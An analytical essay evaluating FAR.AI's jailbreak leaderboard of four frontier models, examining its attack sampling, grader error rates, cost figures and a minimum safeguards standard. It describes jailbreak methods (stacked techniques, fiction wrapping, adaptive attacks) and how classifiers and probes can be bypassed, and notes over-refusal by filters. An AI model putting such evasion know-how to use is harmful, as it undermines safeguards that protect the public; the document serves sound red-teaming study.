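# Whether Publicly Described Production Defences Can Close the Measured Jailbreak Gaps in Frontier AI Models

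## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are programs that learn from very large bodies of text, then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks in response to what a user types. Frontier models are the most capable of these. They contain a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, biology and computer security, some of which would help a person build a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Developers therefore try to make their models refuse requests for such help. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide it anyway.

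In July 2026, FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four frontier models. It found many cheap, reusable jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI concluded that xAI and Google DeepMind could fix the problem with methods their competitors have already published and deployed. Whether those methods are enough depends partly on the evidence and partly on how we define "jailbreak", "safeguard" and especially "enough".

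### Safeguards inside and around a model

The UK government's AI Security Institute defines misuse safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. "Defence" means the same thing.

The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer also trains the same model to be helpful, and the two aims conflict. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive Adam Gleave offers one explanation of jailbreaks, that they bring out the helpful side of the training and leave the cautious side dormant. He compares many successful techniques to conning a gullible person.

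Other safeguards sit around the model. A hosted model runs only on servers belonging to its developer or a partner, so the developer can add checks on every request and answer. A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or whole exchanges and can block them. A reasoning monitor reads the working that many current models write out before they answer. A probe is a small detector that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply, so it sits partly inside the model and partly outside. Anthropic describes its classifiers as part of a larger set of safeguards that includes safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. This arrangement, in which each layer is meant to catch what another misses, is usually called defence in depth.

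There are two reasons to defend both the main model and the layers around it. First, an attacker who gets the main model to comply must still get past a checker with a different task. The checkers are not fully independent, though. Gleave finds it surprising that persuasion sometimes works on the outer layers too, and he thinks probes in particular make the layers less independent, since an attack that disguises the model's activations may defeat several of them at once. Second, retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so a developer who learns of a new jailbreak can respond first by retraining a classifier, which is faster and cheaper.

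None of this helps with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's outer layers. The four models that FAR.AI compared are all hosted.

### Why one lapse matters less than a reusable method

A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to say something offensive once, after an hour of coaxing, is embarrassing, but nobody can do much with it. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading laboratories, distinguishes jailbreaks by whether they can be reused. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information and so lets a user carry out a process that takes many exchanges with the model.

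FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity or explosives. Gleave treats domains separately because they roughly match different kinds of attacker: the people who write ransomware are mostly not the people who build bombs, and a ransomware gang loses nothing if its jailbreak fails on questions about anthrax. The attack also has to cover the attacker's whole task within the domain, so one that got a model to find bugs in code but not to exploit them would not count as universal.

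Rough arithmetic shows why an attack's breadth matters so much. Suppose a project needs eight separate pieces of forbidden help, and the attacker uses a single attack and asks once for each piece. If the attack works on 10% of requests, and each success is independent of the others, it will obtain all eight about one time in a hundred million. At 75%, it will do so about one time in ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real successes are not independent and real attackers ask again. But an attacker whose attack works on only some requests must keep finding new ones for the remaining steps, and Gleave thinks this work is enough to deter many people.

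He also concedes that universal jailbreaks may get too much attention. If an AI assistant can read your email, an attacker needs it to misbehave only once. The same is true for a weapons project that lacks only one hard step, if the model can supply it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also warns that narrower jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous.

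Breadth is also a poor guide to how much an attacker gains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a rating scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores scope separately from capability gain and gives the gain more weight. A jailbreak that unlocks only what the attacker could get from other tools rates low on capability gain, however many requests it works on. Anthropic has proposed a similar scale, on which an attack with no capability gain gets the lowest rating without further scoring. So finding a universal jailbreak establishes that a model's safeguards fail reliably, but how much harm follows depends on what information the model can provide.

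### The sufficiency claim

FAR.AI concluded in its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences exist, and that the methods that would close the gaps are "described publicly and already running in production inside other frontier deployments today". A production defence is a safeguard on a model that the public or paying customers use, as opposed to a research prototype.

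"Sufficiency claim" here means the claim that publicly described production defences are enough to bring the weaker frontier models up to a minimum standard. FAR.AI does not lay it out step by step, but the case for it needs something like the following.

1. The gaps are real. The weaker models do yield universal jailbreaks that the stronger ones resist, and the difference is not an artefact of the test.
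2. The minimum standard is a reasonable floor. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out attacks that any frontier model should withstand, asks for neither too little nor too much.
3. A published defence exists for each weakness that FAR.AI found.
4. These defences are why the strong models passed.
5. Other developers can adopt them at acceptable cost.

Therefore, current techniques can close the gaps.

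FAR.AI puts a lot of weight on the existence of published defences, but a system with a defence for each weakness may still fail when attacks are combined. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that most jailbreak techniques fail on their own and succeed when an attacker stacks several. A developer therefore needs defences that withstand combinations in a live product, where customers complain if the defences get in their way.

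The best evidence that such a system is possible is that two models appear to have one, which is why the fourth premise matters. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed because of the published methods, other developers have a worked example to follow. If Anthropic and OpenAI instead owe much of their result to things they haven't disclosed, such as private training data or months of tuning, the published methods might still be enough on their own, but the claim would lose most of its support. Gleave himself says that the companies have been fairly open about their general approach but have mostly not published the technical details. I think an informed sceptic and FAR.AI are most likely to disagree about whether the general approach is enough to go on.

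The last premise also depends on what counts as "acceptable". That judgement has to include the engineers and computing power a safeguard requires, as well as over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests. A developer could pass a jailbreak test by having its model refuse every question about chemistry, but that would not count as closing the gap. Over-refusal is hardest to avoid where knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, as when a company asks a model to look for vulnerabilities in the company's own software.

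### Three meanings of "sufficient"

There is no settled standard for when safeguards are good enough. For biological misuse, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A claim that defences are sufficient therefore needs to specify what they are sufficient for.

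The defences might be enough to pass a fixed test, which uses static attacks that the tester chooses in advance and does not change in response to the model's answers. They might be enough to deter, by making a jailbreak require so much money, time or skill that most people give up. Or they might be enough to stop a determined and well-funded attacker, who will use adaptive attacks that improve through repeated trials against the target.

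To see how much these differ, imagine a hosted model named Heron. Its developer has read the published work, trained Heron to refuse, put classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and added a monitor that reads its reasoning. A testing group runs a thousand static attacks and finds no universal jailbreak. A student with $200 then spends two evenings trying attacks he finds on the web, gets only refusals and gives up. The defences were enough to pass the test and to deter this student.

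An intelligence service then assigns six specialists to attack Heron for two months and buys several hundred accounts, so that losing a few to bans hardly matters. After each refusal, the specialists look at how far the attempt got and revise it. In the seventh week, they have an attack that works on 80% of harmful cyber requests. Heron has not changed since it passed, and the testers made no mistake. The specialists developed the attack after the test, using Heron's answers to revise it, so it could not have been among the thousand attacks the testers tried.

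Deterrence may also fail if one of the six posts the jailbreak on a forum, because the student can then copy it in a minute. The six spent a combined year of skilled labour finding it, but the student needs no skill to use it, at least until the developer notices and fixes the flaw. This is presumably why Anthropic includes "discoverability" in its draft scale and gives the full score to techniques that are already public. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. They stay useful while the attacker uses them sparingly, but heavy use gets them noticed and patched.

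People in the industry often complain that tests differ from real attacks. Amy Chang, who heads AI threat and security research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that "Real adversaries won't stop at the first refusal" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). She was criticising tests that send a model one message and score the reply. Static testing is a slightly different fault, since a scripted attack can run for several turns and still be static. But her reason applies there too, because a fixed script can't be adjusted to exploit what the model has just revealed.

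FAR.AI claims that the defences are sufficient to pass a fixed test, but explicitly does not claim that they would stop a determined and well-funded attacker. It deliberately left adaptive attacks out of its Minimal Standard, and says in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that meeting the standard does not make a model secure. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that even the leading models are probably not yet robust enough to withstand a nation state or a rich criminal gang, and that his own team needs weeks, not years, to find a universal jailbreak in such models.

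FAR.AI's position on deterrence is less clear. It reports the dollar cost of finding a jailbreak, which resembles a measure of deterrence, but it cautions that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. Gleave thinks two layers that are each hard to bypass would be "pretty good", and that current techniques are not far from achieving this against most attackers, provided those attackers rely on publicly available jailbreaks. This is an expert's judgement that depends on a substantial condition, and the fixed test does not establish it.

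In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that because the leading developers have already done the work, every other developer has "a proven path to the same level of protection". This goes further than the rest of the text, because matching Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would mean doing much more than reaching a floor. Those two models may well resist attacks that the standard leaves out, and a test made of static attacks cannot measure how much of that extra resistance a developer would gain by adopting the published methods. If all five premises hold, they show only that the weaker models can clear the floor.

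## How the gap between models was measured

The case for the sufficiency claim starts from a difference between models, which a test can produce by accident. The test might treat the models unequally, count harmless answers as harmful, or miss successful jailbreaks more often on some models than on others. FAR.AI published enough of its method for outsiders to check most of this. Its jailbreak counts hold up well, and better than the dollar figures in its headlines.

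### The attacks and the requests

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by wrapping it in fiction. The other 44 only assist an attack. They include false claims of authority, ways to disguise the text, and six follow-up messages that the tester writes in advance and sends regardless of the model's reply. FAR.AI adapted most of the techniques because developers tend to block the exact wording of popular jailbreaks, while the ideas behind them still work.

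These 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, of which FAR.AI tried 1,500. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. The red-teamer did not tailor these to any one model, so a specialist attacking a single model could probably do better.

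The attacks had to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, without giving a purpose. The other half openly state a harmful aim. A universal jailbreak must succeed on 54 of a domain's 72 requests, so an attack that succeeds on every request in one half must also succeed on 18 of the 36 in the other.

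Two outside experts rated each of the technical requests. They mostly agreed that the requests were realistic and clearly harmful, though they agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial or educational uses. But when FAR.AI asked the four models to classify the requests, they labelled them harmful or declined to label them in all but one of 1,440 cases.

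FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the 360 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Gemini's safeguards therefore look about as good as the strongest models' until someone uses a jailbreak. A person could get a few answers out of Grok just by repeating requests.

### Grading the answers

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored every answer. One assessed whether the answer complied in usable detail, another whether it addressed what the attacker wanted, and the third how much of a list of harmful details specific to that request it covered. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on coverage of the list.

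Running all 1,500 attacks on every request and model would have taken over two million prompts, so FAR.AI tested them in stages. It first tried every attack on eight requests per domain, a total of 240,000 prompts across the four models. If an attack worked on at least four of the eight, FAR.AI kept it for that model and domain and tried it on 24 new requests, where it had to succeed on half. Attacks that passed this stage were tested on the full 72 requests against the 75% bar.

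To check the graders, FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.9% of the answers that people judged not to be jailbreaks and missed 28.5% of those that people judged to be successful jailbreaks. After a second, blind review of the 84 answers on which graders and people had disagreed, these rates fell to 2.3% and 23.6%. FAR.AI did not recheck the answers on which they had agreed, so the review could only lower the measured error rates.

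Missing 23.6% of the successes makes the 75% threshold much harder to reach. If the errors fall evenly across requests, an attack that works on 75% of them will score about 58%, and an attack must work on about 98% to score 75%. FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The miss rate may be even higher in the search as a whole. People judged 58 of the roughly 200 unflagged answers to be jailbreaks, and FAR.AI balanced the Grok and Gemini part of its sample between flagged and unflagged answers, whereas unflagged answers were presumably far more common in the random search.

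The graders might have missed successful jailbreaks of the strong models. FAR.AI checked 100 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5. Its labellers at first counted five GPT-5.5 answers as missed jailbreaks, but the second look overturned all five, leaving none in the 200. The sample is small, and the models are predecessors of the ones in the final test, but the check gives no reason to think that poor grading produced the zeros.

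### What the search found

An attack appears in this table if it was universal in at least one of the five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok, 77% of the attacks chosen by an expert were universal, compared with 6.3% of those found by random search. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while those from the random search tended to work in only one.

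Chance can't explain the zeros. If random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 as often as they did on Gemini, the probability of all 1,000 failing would be less than one in ten million. The weak points also look like stable features of the models, since random and expert-chosen attacks did best against the same ones. When Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of weak model and domain by average success rate, the two kinds of attack gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders). The same tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the strong results weren't confined to one release.

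The attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks had produced ten in biology on the previous Grok release, 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. xAI's changes between the two releases seem to have helped in biology but hardly anywhere else.

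The graders were least accurate in biology, where they missed a third of the jailbreaks that people had identified, compared with 11% in cyber. A zero in biology is therefore weaker evidence of strong safeguards than a zero in cyber. If the errors were spread evenly across attacks, a biology attack that worked every time would score only about 67% and miss the bar. They can't have been spread quite evenly, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 cleared the bar with the same kind of grading. The biology safeguards may well be better, since developers also block many biology requests before the model generates anything.

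### What a zero leaves open

A search that samples 1,500 combinations out of 100 million could easily miss rare universal jailbreaks. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks against Claude Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random picks would all miss them is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that the share is at most about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n tries with no successes is about 3/n.

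The random search is compatible with Claude Fable 5 having no universal jailbreaks in the space of 100 million combinations, but also with it having about 300,000, or 0.3% of the space.

That calculation assumes that the picks were independent and that every combination was equally likely. FAR.AI spread its picks evenly over the 23 techniques that can carry a request, and some of those may allow many more combinations than others. If so, the 0.3% applies only to attacks drawn the way FAR.AI drew them, and one can't simply multiply it by the total number of combinations. The calculation also assumes that the test detects every universal jailbreak among the picks. If it detected only half of them, the ceiling would double.

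None of the expert's 500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5, which makes a success rate near the 0.3% ceiling for random attacks less likely. On both weak models, the expert's choice of attacks raised the success rate at least twelvefold. If 0.3% of random attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 and expert choice helped as much as it did on the weak models, about 18 of the 500 should have succeeded. This evidence is only suggestive, because the techniques that work on Grok may be exactly the ones Anthropic has trained against.

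### Two prices for a jailbreak

FAR.AI measured the cost of a jailbreak in two ways, and for Grok in cyber the results differ more than eightfold.

The simpler measure divides what FAR.AI spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok's figure for cyber alone is $24, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain.

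An attacker, however, needs only one jailbreak. The second measure is based on a hypothetical attacker who takes the candidate attacks in random order and tries each on eight requests. The attacker discards those that fail more than half the time, puts the rest through a longer test to confirm they are reliable, and stops at the first one that passes.

Timm and colleagues work out how long that test must be from two conditions. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting an attack that really works on only 75% of requests, and an 80% chance of accepting one that works on 85%. Over n requests, the observed success rate scatters around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To meet the first condition, the pass mark must lie 1.645 standard deviations above 75%. To meet the second, it must lie 0.842 standard deviations below 85%. There is room for both only if the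 two distances together fit into the ten points between the rates:

1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n) ≤ 0.10

Solving for n gives 102.6, so the test needs 103 requests. The pass mark should be 85 successes, but FAR.AI's cost formula sets it at 78. That is just above 75% of 103, so an attack with a true success rate of exactly 75% would pass nearly half the time. This error has little effect on comparisons between models. The figure of 103 requests applies only to the hypothetical attacker, since FAR.AI used 72 in its own final stage.

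The cost of the search is then roughly:

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success × redundancy factor

Each candidate gets eight attempts in the first screen, and each one that survives gets another 95. The redundancy factor increases the number of attempts needed when the successful attacks share most of their techniques. The table gives the results for this attacker and for one who skips the screen and runs the full test on every candidate.

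| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

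By this measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken, although it was the cheapest by the other. A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can reverse. Two domains each have 1,000 candidate attacks, and each candidate costs $1.20 to test. In the first domain, 50 candidates work, but they are all variations on one idea and the redundancy factor is 10. In the second, only 20 work, but they have nothing in common, so the factor is 1. The average spend per jailbreak is $24 in the first domain and $60 in the second. An attacker who stops at the first success expects to test 20 candidates in the first domain, which costs $24, and multiplying by the redundancy factor raises this to $240. In the second domain, the cost stays at $60.

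Grok's cyber jailbreaks may well resemble one another in this way. They may also clear the 75% threshold only narrowly, which would have a similar effect because the formula gives such attacks less weight.

The redundancy factor doesn't really apply to the attacker in the story, though. Someone who draws at random from a pool of 1,000 attacks, 50 of which work, will need about 20 draws, however similar the 50 are. Their similarity matters more to the defender, who may be able to stop all of them with one fix.

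The average cost of an attack on Grok that is universal in at least one domain is $58. No attack was universal in biology, so none was universal in all five domains. Neither measure therefore supports FAR.AI's statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 bought an attack on Grok that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested".

### The $14,200 bound

When FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for a model in a domain, it could only report a lower bound on the cost of finding one. It calculated this bound by assuming the highest success rate that the rule of three allows. The bound was $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology.

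These figures are all the same, which is odd because the formula uses each model's own price per attempt and the four companies charge different prices. FAR.AI doesn't explain the match. The spending on Grok suggests that its price, at least, didn't go into the bound. Sixty-three jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650, and the first stage of the random search alone took 40,000 attempts, so an attempt on Grok cost at most nine cents on average. At that price, even an attacker who skipped the screen would reach a bound of only about $3,100 after 1,000 failures, or $4,700 after 1,500. FAR.AI may have applied the same price to every empty cell.

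The bound also seems to leave out the savings from screening. Screening cuts Grok's median cost across the domains from $925 to $164, because the attacker drops bad candidates after eight attempts instead of 103. When almost no candidates survive the screen, it should cut the cost about thirteenfold. Yet Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 bound with and without a screen, and $13,900 when the screen is a single request. They seem to have charged the attacker for nearly the full test on every candidate. If almost no candidates survived, a thirteenfold saving would lower the bound to about $1,100.

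The "hundredfold gap" in FAR.AI's headline compares $14,200 with $58. The $58 is FAR.AI's average spend per jailbreak, while the $14,200 comes from the formula for the sequential attacker and apparently leaves out screening. For attackers who don't screen, the strong models cost at least 15 times as much to break as Grok and at least two to seven times as much as Gemini, depending on the domain. With the discounted bound of $1,100, the minimums would be five to eleven times for Grok and two to four times for Gemini. The true ratios could be far larger, but the test does not establish a hundredfold difference in cost.

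The bound also cannot rank the two models that passed, or show that Grok is as secure in biology as Claude Fable 5. In each case it means only that a search of a certain size found nothing. If FAR.AI had used each model's own price, the more expensive model would have had the higher bound because of its developer's pricing, not its safeguards.

FAR.AI also overstates the bound when it writes that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that amount, because the formula gives an average. If 0.3% of the candidates work, an attacker who tries 33 of them has nearly a one in ten chance of finding one that works, at about a tenth of the average cost.

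### Conditions and omissions

FAR.AI did not run all the models at the same reasoning setting, which controls how much effort a model spends on reasoning before it answers. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. According to Help Net Security, Cisco found that turning reasoning on roughly halved the success of multi-turn attacks on an earlier model, Grok 4.1 Fast. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok and Gemini ran at their highest setting throughout, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium in the first stage and at high only for attacks that got further. This difference favoured the weaker models, so it can't have created the gap.

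Other differences in the testing look harmless. FAR.AI tested Gemini about two weeks before the other three models. It also capped Gemini's answers at a shorter length, but fewer than one answer in a thousand may have been cut off.

All the attacks went through the developers' APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a model, and FAR.AI scored the text of the responses. It did not give the models tools or let them act as agents, so the cyber results concern only what a model will write. A model that writes an exploit in a chat might behave differently when it has access to a real network. The costs cover only API charges, not the attacker's labour or any accounts that the developer bans.

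The biggest omission is that the graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. The people who checked the graders were red-teamers, not chemists or virologists, and their instructions were to judge whether an answer had enough detail for an expert to assess. A precise and confident recipe that doesn't work would therefore still count as a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues reply that the difference in counts is too large for this to reverse the comparison between models. That seems right, since wrong answers from Grok wouldn't make Claude Fable 5 less secure. But the omission means that the test can't measure how much an attacker gains from jailbreaking Grok, which the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale puts first. Whether jailbreaks themselves make a model's answers worse is a separate question.

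### Do other tests find a similar gap?

Other groups have compared some of the same companies' models, mostly older ones, using different attacks. Two of these groups, Cisco and F5 Labs, belong to companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe, but no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

Cisco tested 15 closed models, both with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Help Net Security reported that in the conversations, attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with nearly 25% against GPT-5.4 and 11% to 16% against Claude models. FAR.AI found the same division using a different method. Switching from single messages to conversations raised the success rate by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro but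 lowered it by 35 for Amazon's Nova Lite (Cisco, 2026). A buyer could therefore rank the models quite differently depending on which set of scores they saw.

F5 Labs publishes a monthly index of resistance to common attacks, on which higher scores are better. In August 2026, Grok 4.5 was at the bottom with 45.20, and several Claude models scored around 97 or 98. This is consistent with FAR.AI's findings, but the index is too unstable to add much. F5 Labs (2026) scored Grok 4.3 at 16.25 in July, and a month later the same model scored 70.28. A later copy of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists a newer release, Grok 4.7 High, in third place with 93.31.

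One ranking, from 0DIN, a site that scans models with known jailbreaks, differs. It lists GPT-5.4 as the worst, with 36% of attacks succeeding, compared with 34% for Grok 4.20 and 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. FAR.AI tested none of those three models, and OpenAI may have improved its safeguards between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that OpenAI's safeguards are strong and Google's are weak for every model and every test.

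The most informative comparison comes from an academic paper, *aiXamine* (2026). Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 all scored between 94 and 100 out of 100 against two sets of fixed attacks. Against an adaptive attack, they scored 96, 75, 38 and 20 respectively. That order is close to FAR.AI's, but FAR.AI found a wide gap using only fixed attacks, which barely separated the models in *aiXamine*. The most likely reason is that FAR.AI combined its techniques, so a developer could score well against familiar single attacks and still fail its test badly. Two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models beat Claude 4.5 on the *aiXamine* benchmark, even against the adaptive attack, so a high score is probably not hard to get.

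## What a minimum standard asks for

FAR.AI's test separates strong models from weak ones, but how a model compares with its rivals does not show whether it is safe enough. The sufficiency claim therefore needs a threshold, and FAR.AI provides one in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. The standard is mostly reasonable as a minimum, but its wording is stricter than the test behind the leaderboard, and FAR.AI slightly overstates what a failure proves.

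### What the Standard covers

Timm and colleagues state the requirement in one sentence, which says that models should deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no "known or readily discoverable" instance of the listed jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational help. The requirement applies to the same five domains as the test. The listed jailbreaks are the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection and their combinations.

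The Standard lists attacks and leaves the choice of defences to the developer, although FAR.AI describes it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* as "built entirely from defenses that peer developers have already deployed". Timm and colleagues recommend defences separately, as their best understanding of how to reach the required level of security at low cost. A developer that reached that level another way would presumably comply.

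The Standard leaves out other kinds of harm and, for now, open-weight models, for which FAR.AI is still working out a fair test. It also leaves out adaptive attacks, mainly because of their cost. A tester can run an adaptive search for a handful of requests, but not for every attack and request in a large comparison. That is a sensible reason to postpone them, but Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress, so the omission matters most for the models that pass. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that tracks such weaknesses, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

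The exclusion of adaptive attacks also has an unclear boundary. An attack counts as adaptive because of how the attacker finds it, but the result may be a fixed piece of text that anyone can paste. If that text combines listed techniques and someone posts it on a forum, it seems to become a "known instance" like any other. A model that met the Standard could then fail it without having changed.

### Passing the test is not meeting the Standard

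A model meets the Standard only if no attack of a certain kind works on it, while the test tries only a sample of 1,500 such attacks. One successful attack shows that a model falls short, but even if every sampled attack fails, an untested one might work. FAR.AI has therefore found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the Standard, but it has not established that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol meet it.

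How much this matters depends on whether an attack that costs thousands of dollars to find counts as "readily discoverable". Suppose that one combination in 10,000 works on a model. A random search of 1,000 combinations would find none that work about 90% of the time, so the model would probably pass that part of the test. An attacker who tried each combination on eight requests, at ten cents a request, would spend about $8,000 on average to find one that works, not counting the cost of confirming it.

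Timm and colleagues say only that models should largely withstand attacks that "low-cost automated means" can find. The closest they come to a numerical threshold is the colour-coding in their cost tables, which labels safeguards weak below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. By those bands, the model in the example has strong safeguards and the attack is probably not readily discoverable. But FAR.AI doesn't say that the bands interpret the Standard, and another reader could reasonably set the threshold at $10,000, or use the time a competent person would need instead of money.

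"Reliably" is also vague. An attack could get the same dangerous procedure out of a model every time but fail on the domain's other 71 requests. It would score 1.4%, far below the 75% bar, so the model would pass. Yet the attack would reliably elicit operational help in the ordinary sense of the words, and someone who needed only that procedure would have all the help they required. FAR.AI could settle both points by adding a cost and a success rate to the text of Version 2.0.

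### What a failure proves

FAR.AI treats the Standard as one-sided. Meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model", but failing it "guarantees a lack of state-of-the-art security".

The claim about passing is right, given what the Standard leaves out. The claim about failing assumes that a model is behind its competitors if it falls to an attack they already withstand. That reasoning works for the July results, in which two deployed models resisted everything that broke the other two, but not for the Standard as written. If someone published a combination of listed techniques that broke all four models, all four would fail, and by FAR.AI's rule all four would lack state-of-the-art security. But the state of the art is whatever the best of them have, so they can't all fall short of it.

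A failure should count as proof of substandard safeguards only if at least one comparable deployed model withstands the same attack. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, comes close to this standard by describing failing models as vulnerable to techniques that other frontier developers defend against.

A model may also fail a static test and do well on a harder one. In Cisco's tests, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single-message attacks, but attacks that adapted over a conversation succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate for any model, as Help Net Security reported. Such a model still falls short, because an attacker would simply send single messages. But a buyer can't assume that a model that fails the minimum standard will also do worse than its rivals on every harder test.

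### Three difficult cases

A model that blocks nearly all biology questions would pass in biology. FAR.AI's test wouldn't distinguish it from a model that blocks only dangerous ones, because all 360 requests in the test are harmful. Some current systems may already block too much. With no jailbreak applied, the developers' systems stopped every biology request to Claude Fable 5 before the model generated anything, and between 81% and 100% of those to the other three models, depending on the model and request type. Those rates are good for harmful requests, but they don't measure how many students and pharmacists the same filters turn away. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and switched him to a weaker model.

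The sufficiency claim fails in this case because it treats over-refusal as a drawback. The one-sided rule still holds, since FAR.AI never claimed that a passing model is useful. The word "reasonable" in the Standard might exclude a defence that over-refuses, but FAR.AI doesn't say how to measure it. Other testers do measure over-refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security risks, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and gives each model separate scores for risky answers and needless refusals. Adding a similar set of harmless requests to FAR.AI's test would fix the problem without changing the rest of the test.

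Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered severe, one developer replied that fixing them was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority. Suppose the first developer argues that its model provides no information about chemical weapons that isn't available in a library. The model would still fail the Standard, even if chemical weapons were the only area where it failed. The developer's safeguards would be worse than its competitors', but it could be right that this puts no one in more danger.

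The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks handles the same dispute differently, leaving attacks that provide no capability gain to ordinary policies and security practice. This is a better measure of harm, but it has a flaw. Tom's Hardware notes that the scale measures the gain against tools that include other language models with fewer safeguards. If two models will both explain how to carry out an attack, jailbreaking either one adds nothing to what the other provides. Each developer can point to the other, and neither has a reason to strengthen its safeguards first. FAR.AI's floor avoids this problem because it applies to every model regardless of what the others do.

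The fair response to the developer's argument is to ask for evidence. If specialists with full access to the jailbroken model learn nothing useful about chemical weapons, the failure is minor. Without such a test, the argument rests only on the developer's own judgement.

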